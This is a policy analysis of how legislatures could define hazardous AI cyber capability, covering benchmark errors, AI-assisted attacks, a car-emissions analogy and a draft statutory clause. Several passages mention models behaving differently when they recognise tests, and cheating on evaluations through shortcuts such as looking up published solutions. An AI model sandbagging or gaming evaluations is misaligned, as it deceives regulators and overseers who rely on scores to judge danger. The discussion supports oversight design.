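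A saturated test can't show how far the best model is ahead of a weaker one that also scores close to 100%. But both score above the pass mark, so a definition tied to that test errs by covering too many models, whereas the critics worry that it will cover too few.

Flawed tasks can make test results understate the danger, as critics warn. ExploitGym is a set of 898 real software flaws that a model must turn into working attacks. Its creators told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70% of the flaws allow the required attack under the default settings. If a legislature set a pass mark of 75% on ExploitGym, no model could reach it.

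Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability, but some skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests. To check Anthropic's description, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, which mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The two models had looked alike partly because several of the tests in the original comparison were close to saturated. Newer tests that left room for higher scores showed a difference between them.

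Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. This may explain why AISI's results later improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports later results of 6 of 10 on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. A regulation should require testers to use the version that the developer will release, because otherwise the official score may come from a weaker model.

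Epoch AI could not reach an equally firm conclusion about finding flaws, because it knew of no unsaturated test of this skill in source code. It turned to public records from 21 notable organizations, where the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may reflect greater spending as well as a leap in the models' ability. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners' search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search.

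Some evidence supported that explanation. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that many other programs use to transfer data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear and might lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

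The index alone does not show this distinction. Many attacks require both finding and exploiting flaws, but the available tests could measure progress only in exploiting them. If a law defined hazard by those tests, a model that was much better than its predecessor at finding flaws might look no more dangerous. The evidence doesn't show that Mythos Preview was such a model, but the tests could not have revealed it if it was.

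### Attacks outside the laboratory

Lin and colleagues point out that in late 2025 the leading models scored around 50% or less on Cybench and similar benchmarks, even though attackers were already using AI often and successfully. They take this as a sign that the benchmarks leave out important parts of real hacking.

Another explanation is that people who found the scores reassuring chose a poor pass mark, since solving half of a set of professional-level challenges takes a lot of hacking ability. The benchmarks also measured models working alone, whereas criminals worked alongside them. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, people stepped in at the critical decisions. A model that gets stuck halfway through a test may be very useful to an attacker who knows how to get it moving again.

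*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques, to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 84.4% sought help with avoiding defenses, and only 6.5% used a model to move from machine to machine inside a network. Anthropic rated the second group as riskier on average.

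The group behind the espionage campaign had the highest possible risk score, but its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude link those techniques into a mostly automated operation. The catalog had no entry for this ability, so a test that sampled techniques from the catalog would have missed it. The study covers only users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and Anthropic invented the risk score. The study is better evidence of which skills tests should include than of how common these attacks are.

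Hardly any test suite scores a model on deceiving employees, staying hidden for months, recruiting accomplices or changing plans as defenders respond.

The record of incidents only partly supports the critics. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, since better detection and other changes could also explain the trends. It also said in February that AI systems could not yet carry out attacks autonomously from start to finish. The July 2026 incidents made that judgement out of date, though Epoch AI had already expected such an attack to be possible, partly because of benchmark scores. Tests had understated the danger in 2025, but by mid-2026 they may have been a better guide to it than many experts were.

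### Where tests exaggerate

One set of scores can contain errors in both directions. The developer Reflection tested Beam, a model with downloadable weights, on 50 of Irregular's capture-the-flag challenges. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model solved 9 of 14 easy challenges, roughly half of the 21 medium ones and more of the 14 hard ones than almost any rival did. It failed the single expert challenge.

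Reflection acknowledged that its harness was not tuned for hacking and that a better one could raise the scores materially. The scores could also overstate the danger, because the challenges were isolated puzzles, while real attackers face active defenders and less clearly defined problems. The tests also left out staying inside a system after a break-in, finding new flaws on a large scale and attacking hardened real-world targets. Reflection judged neither kind of error large enough to change its conclusion and rated the cyber risk "Limited", meaning that the model causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders.

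Beam's results on the easy challenges give some reason to doubt that conclusion, though it may still be right. Beam missed five of them, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all, yet it did unusually well on the hard ones. The harness or the model's safety training may have lowered its score. Because anyone can download Beam and build a better harness, an understated score matters more than it would for a model that its developer could withdraw.

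The absence of defenders is the largest known source of exaggeration. AISI says its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. It concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the results don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured how much difference defenders can make. They ran an AI attacker on simulated networks, first undefended and then with an AI defender that hardened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when nobody was defending and none against the best defense. On a military-grade range, it went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none. The defense helped less on a business network, where the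 attacker progressed at a third of the speed and took over 45% fewer machines.

On three of these networks, the same model would have scored 100% without a defender and 0% with one. But the results depended on how good the defender was. When a smaller AI model defended the business network, it failed to change passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security tools and others for a provider of commercial cyber ranges, so they have an interest in showing that active defense works.

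How much an undefended range exaggerates the danger also depends on the target. A large bank may have staff watching its network all night, while a small hospital may have nobody. Attackers can try many targets. If active defense cut a model's success rate from 60% to 2%, an attacker who tried 500 companies would still break into about ten of them. A score from an undefended range can therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended company and still be a fair warning about the economy as a whole.

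Simplified targets have a similar effect. Booz Allen gave models a small program with a planted flaw, and they all scored close to the maximum. It then gave them a large, real software library with a subtle, previously unseen flaw. Only Anthropic's frontier models identified the flaw, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web points out that this conflicts with the firm's statement that all nine frontier models tested scored zero on the real flaw. Even so, the planted flaw clearly made most of the models look better at finding flaws than they were.

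An AI system's performance can also differ between hacking tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but failed to solve a single challenge in a professional one. They add that good results on tests that provide a program's source code don't reliably predict success in attacks where the code is hidden.

Leaked test items also exaggerate a model's ability, and shortcuts such as looking up a published solution can do the same, as AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains. Keeping tasks private reduces both problems. Reflection could rule out memorized solutions because Irregular does not publish its challenges.

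### Goodhart's law and the car makers

Most published hacking scores come from tests in which a high score carried no direct legal penalty. Some developers use high scores to advertise their models to security professionals. The errors in these scores may be a poor guide to the errors that would appear if a law imposed burdensome duties on developers whose models reached a set score.

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it to control the economy. A hacking score depends partly on the model's general ability and partly on features specific to the test, such as the format of the puzzles and the harness. As long as nobody has a reason to push the score down, it rises with ability and is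 a useful guide. If a score of 50% triggers restrictions, a developer whose model scores 55% has two ways to avoid them. It can make the model worse at hacking, which may also make it worse at the programming that customers pay for, or it can change only how the model performs on that test, which usually costs less.

A developer can get a score that understates a model's danger without cheating. It can choose the least effective harness the test permits, train the model to be cautious about requests that resemble the test, or stop looking for better instructions once the score is low enough. Each choice might be defensible, but together they would make the score a worse measure of danger. Models may also perform differently when tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

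Car emissions are probably the best-measured example of test results understating the real figure. For many years European regulators measured a new car's carbon dioxide emissions on rollers in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, compared the official figures with fuel records from about a million cars on the road. Emissions on the road were about 9% higher than the official figures for cars sold in 2001, and about 42% higher for those sold in 2015.

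The official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometer to about 120 over that period. Adding the gap to each figure gives emissions on the road of

$$170 \times 1.09 \approx 185 \quad\text{and}\quad 120 \times 1.42 \approx 170.$$

New cars' CO2 emissions fell by 50 grams per kilometre in official tests but by only about 15 on the road. Manufacturers achieved much of the difference legally, by preparing test cars carefully and using every tolerance in the procedure. The gap widened faster after the European Union adopted binding targets in 2009, which is consistent with Goodhart's law.

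Volkswagen went further and broke the law with its test-detecting software. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxide pollution, and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its vehicles worldwide contained the software.

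European regulators responded by requiring new car models, from September 2017, to pass a drive on public roads with measuring equipment on board, as well as a laboratory test. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the allowance later fell to about 1.5 times. Regulators also introduced a more demanding laboratory test for carbon dioxide, and from 2021 required new cars to record their fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars still emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, largely because people drove them on electricity less often than assumed in the official test.

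This history supports the critics on the most important point. When a low result was worth money to the companies being tested, the errors favored them and grew for more than a decade. Better testing then narrowed the gap for ordinary cars, but people used plug-in hybrids in ways the new test did not account for.

Hacking tests may be more vulnerable than emissions tests because nobody can directly measure the danger a model poses in ordinary use. Studies on live networks, like the one by Lin and colleagues on a university network, are perhaps the closest equivalent to road testing. These studies are slow, need the owner's permission, and can harm people who use the network. Because of that risk, both the researchers and the university's staff watched the AI systems closely. AISI plans to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would be safer but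 still artificial.

### Would judgement do better?

Defenders of measurable definitions reply that experts who judge a model without a fixed test can also understate its danger, and that a mistaken judgment is harder to discover than a wrong number. These experts see the same failed attempts, may depend on the same developer for information, and face the same pressure to approve a release.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on hacking tasks doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the revised trend predicted. AISI underestimated progress both times, as the critics would expect. But because it had published a figure and a method, it could see the mistake and correct it within months. A statement that models were improving "rapidly" would have remained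 true throughout but been of little use to a regulator.

Because the emissions limit was a number, researchers could show that Volkswagen's cars exceeded it. If the law had required only "reasonably clean" engines, the company could have argued for years about what that meant. OpenAI's staff underestimated their own model before the July 2026 incidents, although they knew far more about it than outsiders did.

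A regulator can also allow for a known error with a margin. AISI found that each doubling of the computing budget raised success rates by about the same amount. If $S(B)$ is a model's score with budget $B$, and $k$ is the gain per doubling, then

$$S(B) = S(B_0) + k \log_2 \frac{B}{B_0}.$$

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The gain is 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, so $k$ is about 5.4 points per doubling. Suppose testers use 50 million tokens, but the regulator worries about attackers who can use 200 million. Those two extra doublings would add about 11 points. If a 50% score with 200 million tokens would indicate danger, the pass mark in the official test should be about 39%.

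This works only while the pattern holds, and it can't hold close to 100%. Newer models also gain more from extra computing power than older ones, so a margin that was generous for last year's models may be too small for this year's. The regulator would have to measure $k$ again for each generation. Reusing an old value would be like correcting the official emissions figures of 2015 by the 9% gap of 2001.

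A margin won't help with a skill that nobody tests, since there is no score to adjust. It will also do little against a developer that deliberately lowers its results, because the developer can respond to a stricter pass mark by lowering them further. A margin also catches more harmless models. Scores from an undefended range already overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company, and a margin would add to that error.

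Whether the critics are right therefore depends on what someone concludes from the score. The evidence strongly supports them if the conclusion is that a model can't complete a certain kind of task, because larger budgets and better harnesses have repeatedly revealed abilities that earlier tests missed. A legal penalty for high scores would probably make this error worse. But most current tests overstate a model's ability to break into a well-defended organization. The evidence for that is thinner, because few researchers have tested models against active defenders, and some of those who have also sell defensive products.

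Nobody has shown which error is larger for the total harm a model would cause. That depends on how many organizations are poorly defended and how attackers use the model, and a capability score measures neither. The critics' claim is too broad for hacking tests in general, but it holds for the decision that worries them most, exempting a model because its score is low. None of the evidence shows that experts would make that decision more accurately without the score.

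## Combining a test with a general clause

A legislature can use a test without treating a low score as proof that a model is safe. It can let high scores trigger duties and add a *general clause*, which relies on other evidence to cover dangerous models that the test misses. The drafter then has to decide how much legal weight a score carries.

### What a score can decide

There are at least four ways to combine a score with other evidence.

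| Design | Model that reaches the pass mark | Model below the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Duties apply | Duties can still apply, on other evidence |
| Presumption | Duties apply unless the developer disproves the danger | No duties unless the regulator proves the danger |
| Safe harbour | Duties apply if the other evidence also points to danger | Exempt |
| One piece of evidence | Depends on all the evidence | Depends on all the evidence |

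The floor best fits the known errors in hacking tests because it gives successes more legal weight than failures. But a developer whose model scores low can never be sure of being exempt, and a harmless model that reaches the mark cannot be exempted.

If the test score is treated as a presumption, either the developer or the regulator can rebut it. The EU's AI Act already uses a presumption for computing power. But a presumption reopens arguments that the test was meant to settle, and it may also favour developers. They know much more about their models than the regulator does, so they will find it easier to rebut a high score than the regulator will to rebut a low one.

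A safe harbour would give developers the most certainty, but it would make a low score decisive, and a low score is the least trustworthy result. It would also give developers a strong reason to produce one.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group treats scores as one piece of evidence in a holistic judgement about a model. This discards no information, but it loses most of the advance notice and comparability that make a test attractive.

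### Drink-driving and drug-driving

British law has combined a numerical limit with a general offence for decades. Section 5 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it an offence to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the breath, blood or urine. Section 4 makes it an offence to drive while "unfit to drive through drink or drugs", and the Act defines unfit drivers as those whose ability to drive properly is impaired. A driver below the limit can therefore still be guilty under section 4, and driving well is no defence to exceeding the limit under section 5.

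Police and prosecutors use the fixed limit far more often than the general clause. *The Drink- and Drug-Driving Offences and the Criminal Law Paradigm* (Callow, 2014) describes driving with excess alcohol as by far the most commonly prosecuted of these offences. *Operation Limit* (NRPOII) lists 5,152 arrests under section 5 and 714 under section 4 during a winter police campaign, a ratio of about seven to one. Section 4 also covers drugs, so the ratio for alcohol alone is probably higher.

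For drugs, England and Wales had only the general offence until March 2015, when they added fixed limits for particular drugs. Courts convicted 879 people of drug-driving in 2014 and about 8,500 in 2016, not counting the last six weeks of that year, according to Road Safety GB's *New legislation leads to 867% rise in drug drive convictions* (2017). Easier proof was probably not the only cause of the rise, since police were also using saliva tests at the roadside.

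The new limits did make proof much easier, though. Under section 4, a prosecutor has to show that the driver was impaired and that drugs caused the impairment. Risk Solutions' *Evaluation of the new drug driving legislation, one year after its introduction* (2017) found that about 80% of these prosecutions succeeded, compared with 98% under the new limits in 2015. The 98% may be somewhat too high, because contested cases take longer and many had not yet reached trial. The Scottish Police Authority (2024) also considers section 4 cases significantly harder to prove, partly because the roadside impairment test is subjective.

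The general offence, section 4, remained in force after the change. Risk Solutions found about as many drug-driving prosecutions under it in 2015 as in 2014, which suggests that police used the new offence in addition to the old one. In its guidance *Road Traffic*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tells prosecutors to charge section 4 when a driver is under the limit but there is enough evidence of impairment. Section 4 also applies to drugs that are not on the list, and the CPS suggests it for drivers who took a listed drug as prescribed but were still impaired. A general clause on cyber hazard would similarly cover models that are more dangerous than their scores suggest and skills the test leaves out.

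### The credible evidence rule

The US Clean Air Act had the opposite problem, a test with no alternative way to prove a violation. Regulations limited what a factory could emit and specified an official method, called a reference test, for measuring emissions. In *Kaiser Steel*, a federal court in California held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could use only the reference test to prove a violation of one such regulation. *The Clean Air Act's Credible Evidence Rule*, an article in a Vermont law review, describes the ruling as severely limiting the agency's enforcement powers.

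The reference tests poorly represented ordinary emissions. EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) explains that factories typically did one test every five years, at a cost of up to $100,000. They usually scheduled and ran the tests themselves, so they could tune their equipment beforehand. An AI developer that runs its own hacking test has much the same freedom.

Congress overruled *Kaiser Steel* in 1990. In 1997 the EPA changed its regulations so that either side could use any credible evidence, such as data from continuous monitors, engineering analyses and witness testimony (*Clean Air Act Credible Evidence Rule Finalized*, 1997).

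The reference test remained the benchmark, so other evidence had to be relevant to whether the factory would have passed that test if someone had run it at the time. For instance, the official method for measuring smoke uses a trained observer, who must stand with the sun at a certain angle. An electronic monitor has its own light source, so a prosecutor who relied on its readings would not have to prove that the sun was shining.

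The EPA rule therefore gives prosecutors more ways to prove the same violation, while section 4 of the British Act creates a separate offence. If a developer runs a hacking test on its model with poor software and outsiders get a much higher score on the same tasks, a credible evidence rule like the EPA's lets the regulator use the higher score. The rule doesn't help with a skill that the official tasks leave out, such as deceiving employees. A clause like section 4 can cover that skill, but a breach is harder to prove. A drafter worried about both poor testing and omitted skills needs both kinds of provision.

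There seems to be no published count of how often US enforcers have relied on evidence other than the official test. When EPA issued the rule, it pointed to at least two court cases that citizens had already won with such evidence, including one about a power plant with more than 19,000 violations of its smoke limits. The agency knew of no increase in citizens' lawsuits in the five states that had already clarified their rules in the same way. In *Test Methods Matter*, Howard, Guerrero and Ohta argue that the official methods can survive the rule and that courts have limited its reach.

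### Estimating harm from a score

Some critics would replace the pass mark with an estimate of risk. Jackson and colleagues object that company thresholds are yes-or-no, so a model counts as safe just below the line and risky just above it. They propose a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show how variables affect one another. Each variable has a probability for each possible state, and new evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

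Their example is phishing. The variables include how well an AI writes and how good a company's email filter is, and the final outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The published diagram has no worked probabilities, but a smaller version shows how the calculation goes. Suppose analysts think that a new model has a 30% chance of writing phishing messages at expert level. It then passes a writing test that 90% of expert-level models would pass, along with 20% of weaker ones. The probability that it writes at expert level rises to

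$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.66.$$

In a 2024 experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, fully automated AI phishing got 54% of its targets to click, compared with 12% for traditional messages. If expert-level and weaker models achieve those two rates, the chance that someone who receives this model's message will click is

$$0.66 \times 0.54 + 0.34 \times 0.12 \approx 0.40.$$

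If a filter stops half of the messages, the chance falls to 20%. If it stops 97%, roughly the detection rate of an AI model in the same experiment, the chance falls to about 1%. The tested model and its result are the same in both cases, so a pass mark can't reflect the difference.

The problem is that the result depends on the analysts' starting estimate of 30%. If another team had started with 10%, the same test result would have raised its estimate to only 33%, half the analysts' final figure. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. They also warn that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and that companies in the industry may exaggerate threats such as phishing in their reports to increase demand. Even a reliable network would not determine how much risk society should tolerate.

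If a law used such a network as its trigger, two honest assessors could again reach opposite findings from the same score. The network would be more useful earlier, when a regulator chooses the pass mark and decides which skills to test next. By changing one probability at a time, the regulator can see which ones affect the result most. In this example, the better filter reduces clicks about seventeenfold, while changes in the model's writing alter them by at most a factor of 4.5.

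### Regulating the company

A law can also rely less on a model's score by basing legal duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

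The best argument for basing duties on a company's spending in a law on cyber hazard is that a developer then has the same duties whatever it finds in its models. If duties depend instead on a model's dangerous abilities, the developer has a reason not to look for them. Basing duties on spending also avoids disputes about when a modified model becomes a new one, because the law can require regular reports on dangerous capabilities in all of a company's systems. It can also cover dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as poor vetting of employees or many small models working together.

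A developer could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Company-based regulation might not be enough if models from companies well behind the frontier also became dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer to this problem.

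California's SB 53 combines the two approaches in a way that narrows its coverage. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, most of the law's requirements apply only if the developer's revenue and the model's training computation both exceed their thresholds, so a very rich company can avoid many of them by training efficiently. A law that required only one of these conditions would cover more models, including some from small companies.

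Spending is a good way to decide who has to test and report, since an accountant can check it before anyone knows what a model can do. But a company's spending doesn't show which of its models can break into a hospital's computer systems, so a law still needs a definition that refers to the model itself.

### A model clause

The following draft uses a floor, a general clause and a company-based duty to test. The developer of a hazardous model would have to apply stronger safeguards and limit the model's riskiest functions to verified users. The numbers are illustrative, and a separate regulation would specify the tasks, tools, budget and attempts.

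1. A model is hazardous if it solves at least 25 of the 50 scored tasks without using a published or stolen answer. If it solves 19 to 31, the developer or the regulator may require one further run of 150 tasks. The model is then hazardous if it solves at least 100 of the 200.
2. The regulator may also find a model hazardous if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the model can gain unauthorized access to organizations' networks at least as reliably as a security professional with one year's experience. The model may do so alone, or with a user who has no security experience and a budget of $1,000 per attack.
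3. For a finding under paragraph 2, the regulator may use only:
   - a documented incident in which the model, or someone using it, gained unauthorized access to a real network
   - a demonstration that an independent tester has repeated
   - a controlled comparison of people working with and without the model
   - a run of the official tasks with different tools or instructions, at a cost of no more than $1,000 per task
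   - the developer's own records of what the model can do.
4. A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development must test each model before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. With the score, it must submit a list of the hacking skills it did not test and any evidence it has of the kinds listed in paragraph 3.
5. The regulator must give the developer written reasons and the evidence for any finding, and must publish them without details that would help an attacker. The developer may appeal to an independent tribunal within 30 days. If it appeals a finding under paragraph 2, the finding expires after 90 days unless the tribunal confirms it.
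6. The test lapses 18 months after publication, or once models from two developers have each solved 45 of the 50 tasks. Until a new test takes effect, the developer of a model that reaches the old pass mark must report the model and monitor its use. The regulator may restrict that model only under paragraph 2.

Paragraph 2 compares the model with a person instead of using the word "significant". Company frameworks already contain a few such comparisons. Meta's framework, which Jackson and colleagues quote, refers to software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find.

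The closed list in paragraph 3 departs from the American precedent. The EPA proposed a list of evidence that courts would presume to be credible, then dropped it as confusing and unnecessary because judges routinely decide what to admit. Here the regulator would restrict a model before any judge had seen the evidence, so it seems reasonable to limit what the regulator can use. However, a new and convincing kind of evidence wouldn't count until somebody amended the list.

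The duty to declare in paragraph 4 could become a burden if a developer had to search everything it had ever written about a model. Factories complained that the credible evidence rule would make them go through every file drawer before certifying that they complied. EPA answered that they did not have to look for every possible document but could not ignore obvious evidence against themselves, and the same answer would work for developers.

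### When the test should lapse

An 18-month time limit alone would be too slow. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores nearly tripled in three months of 2025, so a test could become useless long before the 18 months had passed. The limit of 45 tasks addresses this, because a model that solves 45 out of 50 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%, which makes it hard to distinguish from a much better model.

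A pass mark isn't necessarily too low just because most new models exceed it. Every new car can exceed the speed limit, but that isn't a reason to raise the limit. If a model that solves half of the tasks can do serious damage, it can still do so after its competitors reach the same level. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with existing AI systems can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. The regulator should therefore base each new pass mark on what attackers could do with a model at that level, even if most new models will exceed it.

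There are still good reasons to replace a saturated test. The regulator can no longer use it to tell which models need the strictest safeguards, and defenders may have improved so much that its tasks no longer represent a real threat. The regulator should be able to raise or lower the pass mark, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an official could only raise the computing threshold.

Paragraph 6 keeps only light duties in force between tests because, if the old score still triggered every restriction, a delay in replacing the test could burden many harmless models. But if the old score triggered no duties at all, officials could exempt the whole industry by failing to finish the new test. Starting work on the replacement when the first model solves 35 tasks would make a gap less likely.

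### Four invented models

Alder solves 38 of the 50 tasks, so it is hazardous under paragraph 1. Its developer points out that it sells Alder only to banks with well-monitored networks. That may affect which safeguards are suitable, but it doesn't change the finding. The developer could appeal if the score was wrong. If the logs showed that 14 of the successes came from published solutions, the score would fall to 24 and either side could ask for the larger test.

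The model from the earlier example, here called Birch, solves 21 of the 50 tasks. The regulator asks for the larger test and Birch solves 84 of 200, so its score does not classify it as hazardous. Six months later, a university team gives it better software and it solves 110 of the same 200 tasks for less than $1,000 each. Paragraph 3 allows that result as evidence. If the pass mark reflects what people with a year's experience can do, the result probably justifies a finding under paragraph 2, though the developer could reasonably argue on appeal that 55% is only a little above the mark. Under a safe harbour, the university's result would have had no legal effect.

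Cedar solves only 9 tasks on the official test, which is below any reasonable pass mark, but it is very good at persuading people. Its developer declares that it did not test this skill, so the regulator commissions a trial at companies that have agreed to take part. People with no security experience get into 14 of 20 networks with Cedar's help and 1 of 20 without it. Professionals with a year's experience, working without Cedar, get into 10 of 20. Twenty networks is a small sample, but the result makes it more likely than not that Cedar meets the definition.

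Elm solves 16 tasks. A company the government trusts reports that it has found a way to turn Elm into a "cyber weapon", but won't share the details. The regulator cannot restrict Elm on that report alone, because no independent tester has repeated the demonstration. If the report is right, a dangerous model stays available while someone tries to reproduce the result. A legislature could allow a two-week emergency restriction to cover that period, but some of these restrictions would apply to harmless models.

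The clause would have required the government to show similar proof before restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, though it would not have settled the dispute over the model's safeguards. It would also have let a regulator count the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence against the OpenAI models involved, regardless of their scores.

### Does the general clause bring vagueness back?

Paragraph 2 leaves some legal uncertainty. Lawyers could argue for a long time about which professionals and networks it refers to. A developer can run the official test itself, but it can't cheaply repeat the trial that identified Cedar as hazardous.

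Industry raised a similar objection to the credible evidence rule, arguing that factories would lack fair warning unless EPA listed every kind of evidence it might use. EPA replied that fair warning concerns the standard a company has to meet, and that the rule changed only how to prove a breach. That reply works for Birch, since the university used the official tasks, but not for Cedar, because persuasion is outside the official test and paragraph 2 adds a second definition of hazard.

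The draft limits the harm from this vagueness without removing it. The developer sees the reasons and the evidence, and an appeal puts a time limit on the restriction. The list of untested skills also shows the developer of a model like Cedar where the regulator is likely to look. About four in five drug-driving prosecutions succeeded before the fixed limits existed, which suggests that a general offence can work. But a new cyber clause would start without the decided cases that help courts interpret "unfit to drive".

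Numerical limits also leave more room for discretion and confusion than their supporters tend to admit. The legal limit for alcohol in breath is 35 micrograms, but under CPS guidance prosecutors won't charge a driver with exceeding it unless the reading is at least 40. Callow concludes that most drivers don't understand the limit at all, although it is scientifically precise. AI developers are better placed than drivers, because they have the staff and equipment to measure their own models before release.

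### Does the test become the ceiling?

Supporters of broad definitions have the opposite worry. Once officials have a convenient number, they may stop looking for anything else. A test written as a minimum requirement would then become the most they check in practice.

British police and officials had the same concern about the saliva test. A positive result lets police arrest the driver and ask for a blood sample, and some officers might then see no need to record how impaired the driver was. Risk Solutions found a formal roadside impairment test in only 7% of saliva test records, though some officers may not have filled in that part of the form. In some cases nobody could take blood, usually because the driver had poor veins. Officers had collected evidence of impairment in only about 5% of cases where medical reasons or a fear of needles prevented a sample. In the rest, the fixed-limit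 charge was impossible and there was little evidence for the general one.

That is a serious warning, even though section 4 prosecutions did not fall in 2015. Officers seem to have kept using the general offence where they always had, but not to have collected the evidence they needed to use it as a backup.

Police deal with thousands of drivers and need quick decisions, but an AI regulator would see perhaps five frontier models a year and can examine every one that scores below the threshold. Pressure from developers will be a harder problem, because they will say that a low score cleared their model. The statute should therefore state that a low score is no defence to a finding under paragraph 2. Similarly, under American air pollution law, a factory's permit can protect it from claims that it failed to monitor its emissions properly, but not from liability for exceeding the limits.

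The legislature can also make it harder to neglect the general clause. It could assign enforcement of the clause to staff who don't run the official test and give them their own budget for trials like Cedar's. For each model below the mark, these staff would have to explain in writing why they did or did not investigate the skills the developer left untested. The regulator should publish the number of investigations and findings each year. If developers keep declaring untested skills and the number of investigations stays at zero, the regulator is enforcing only the test.
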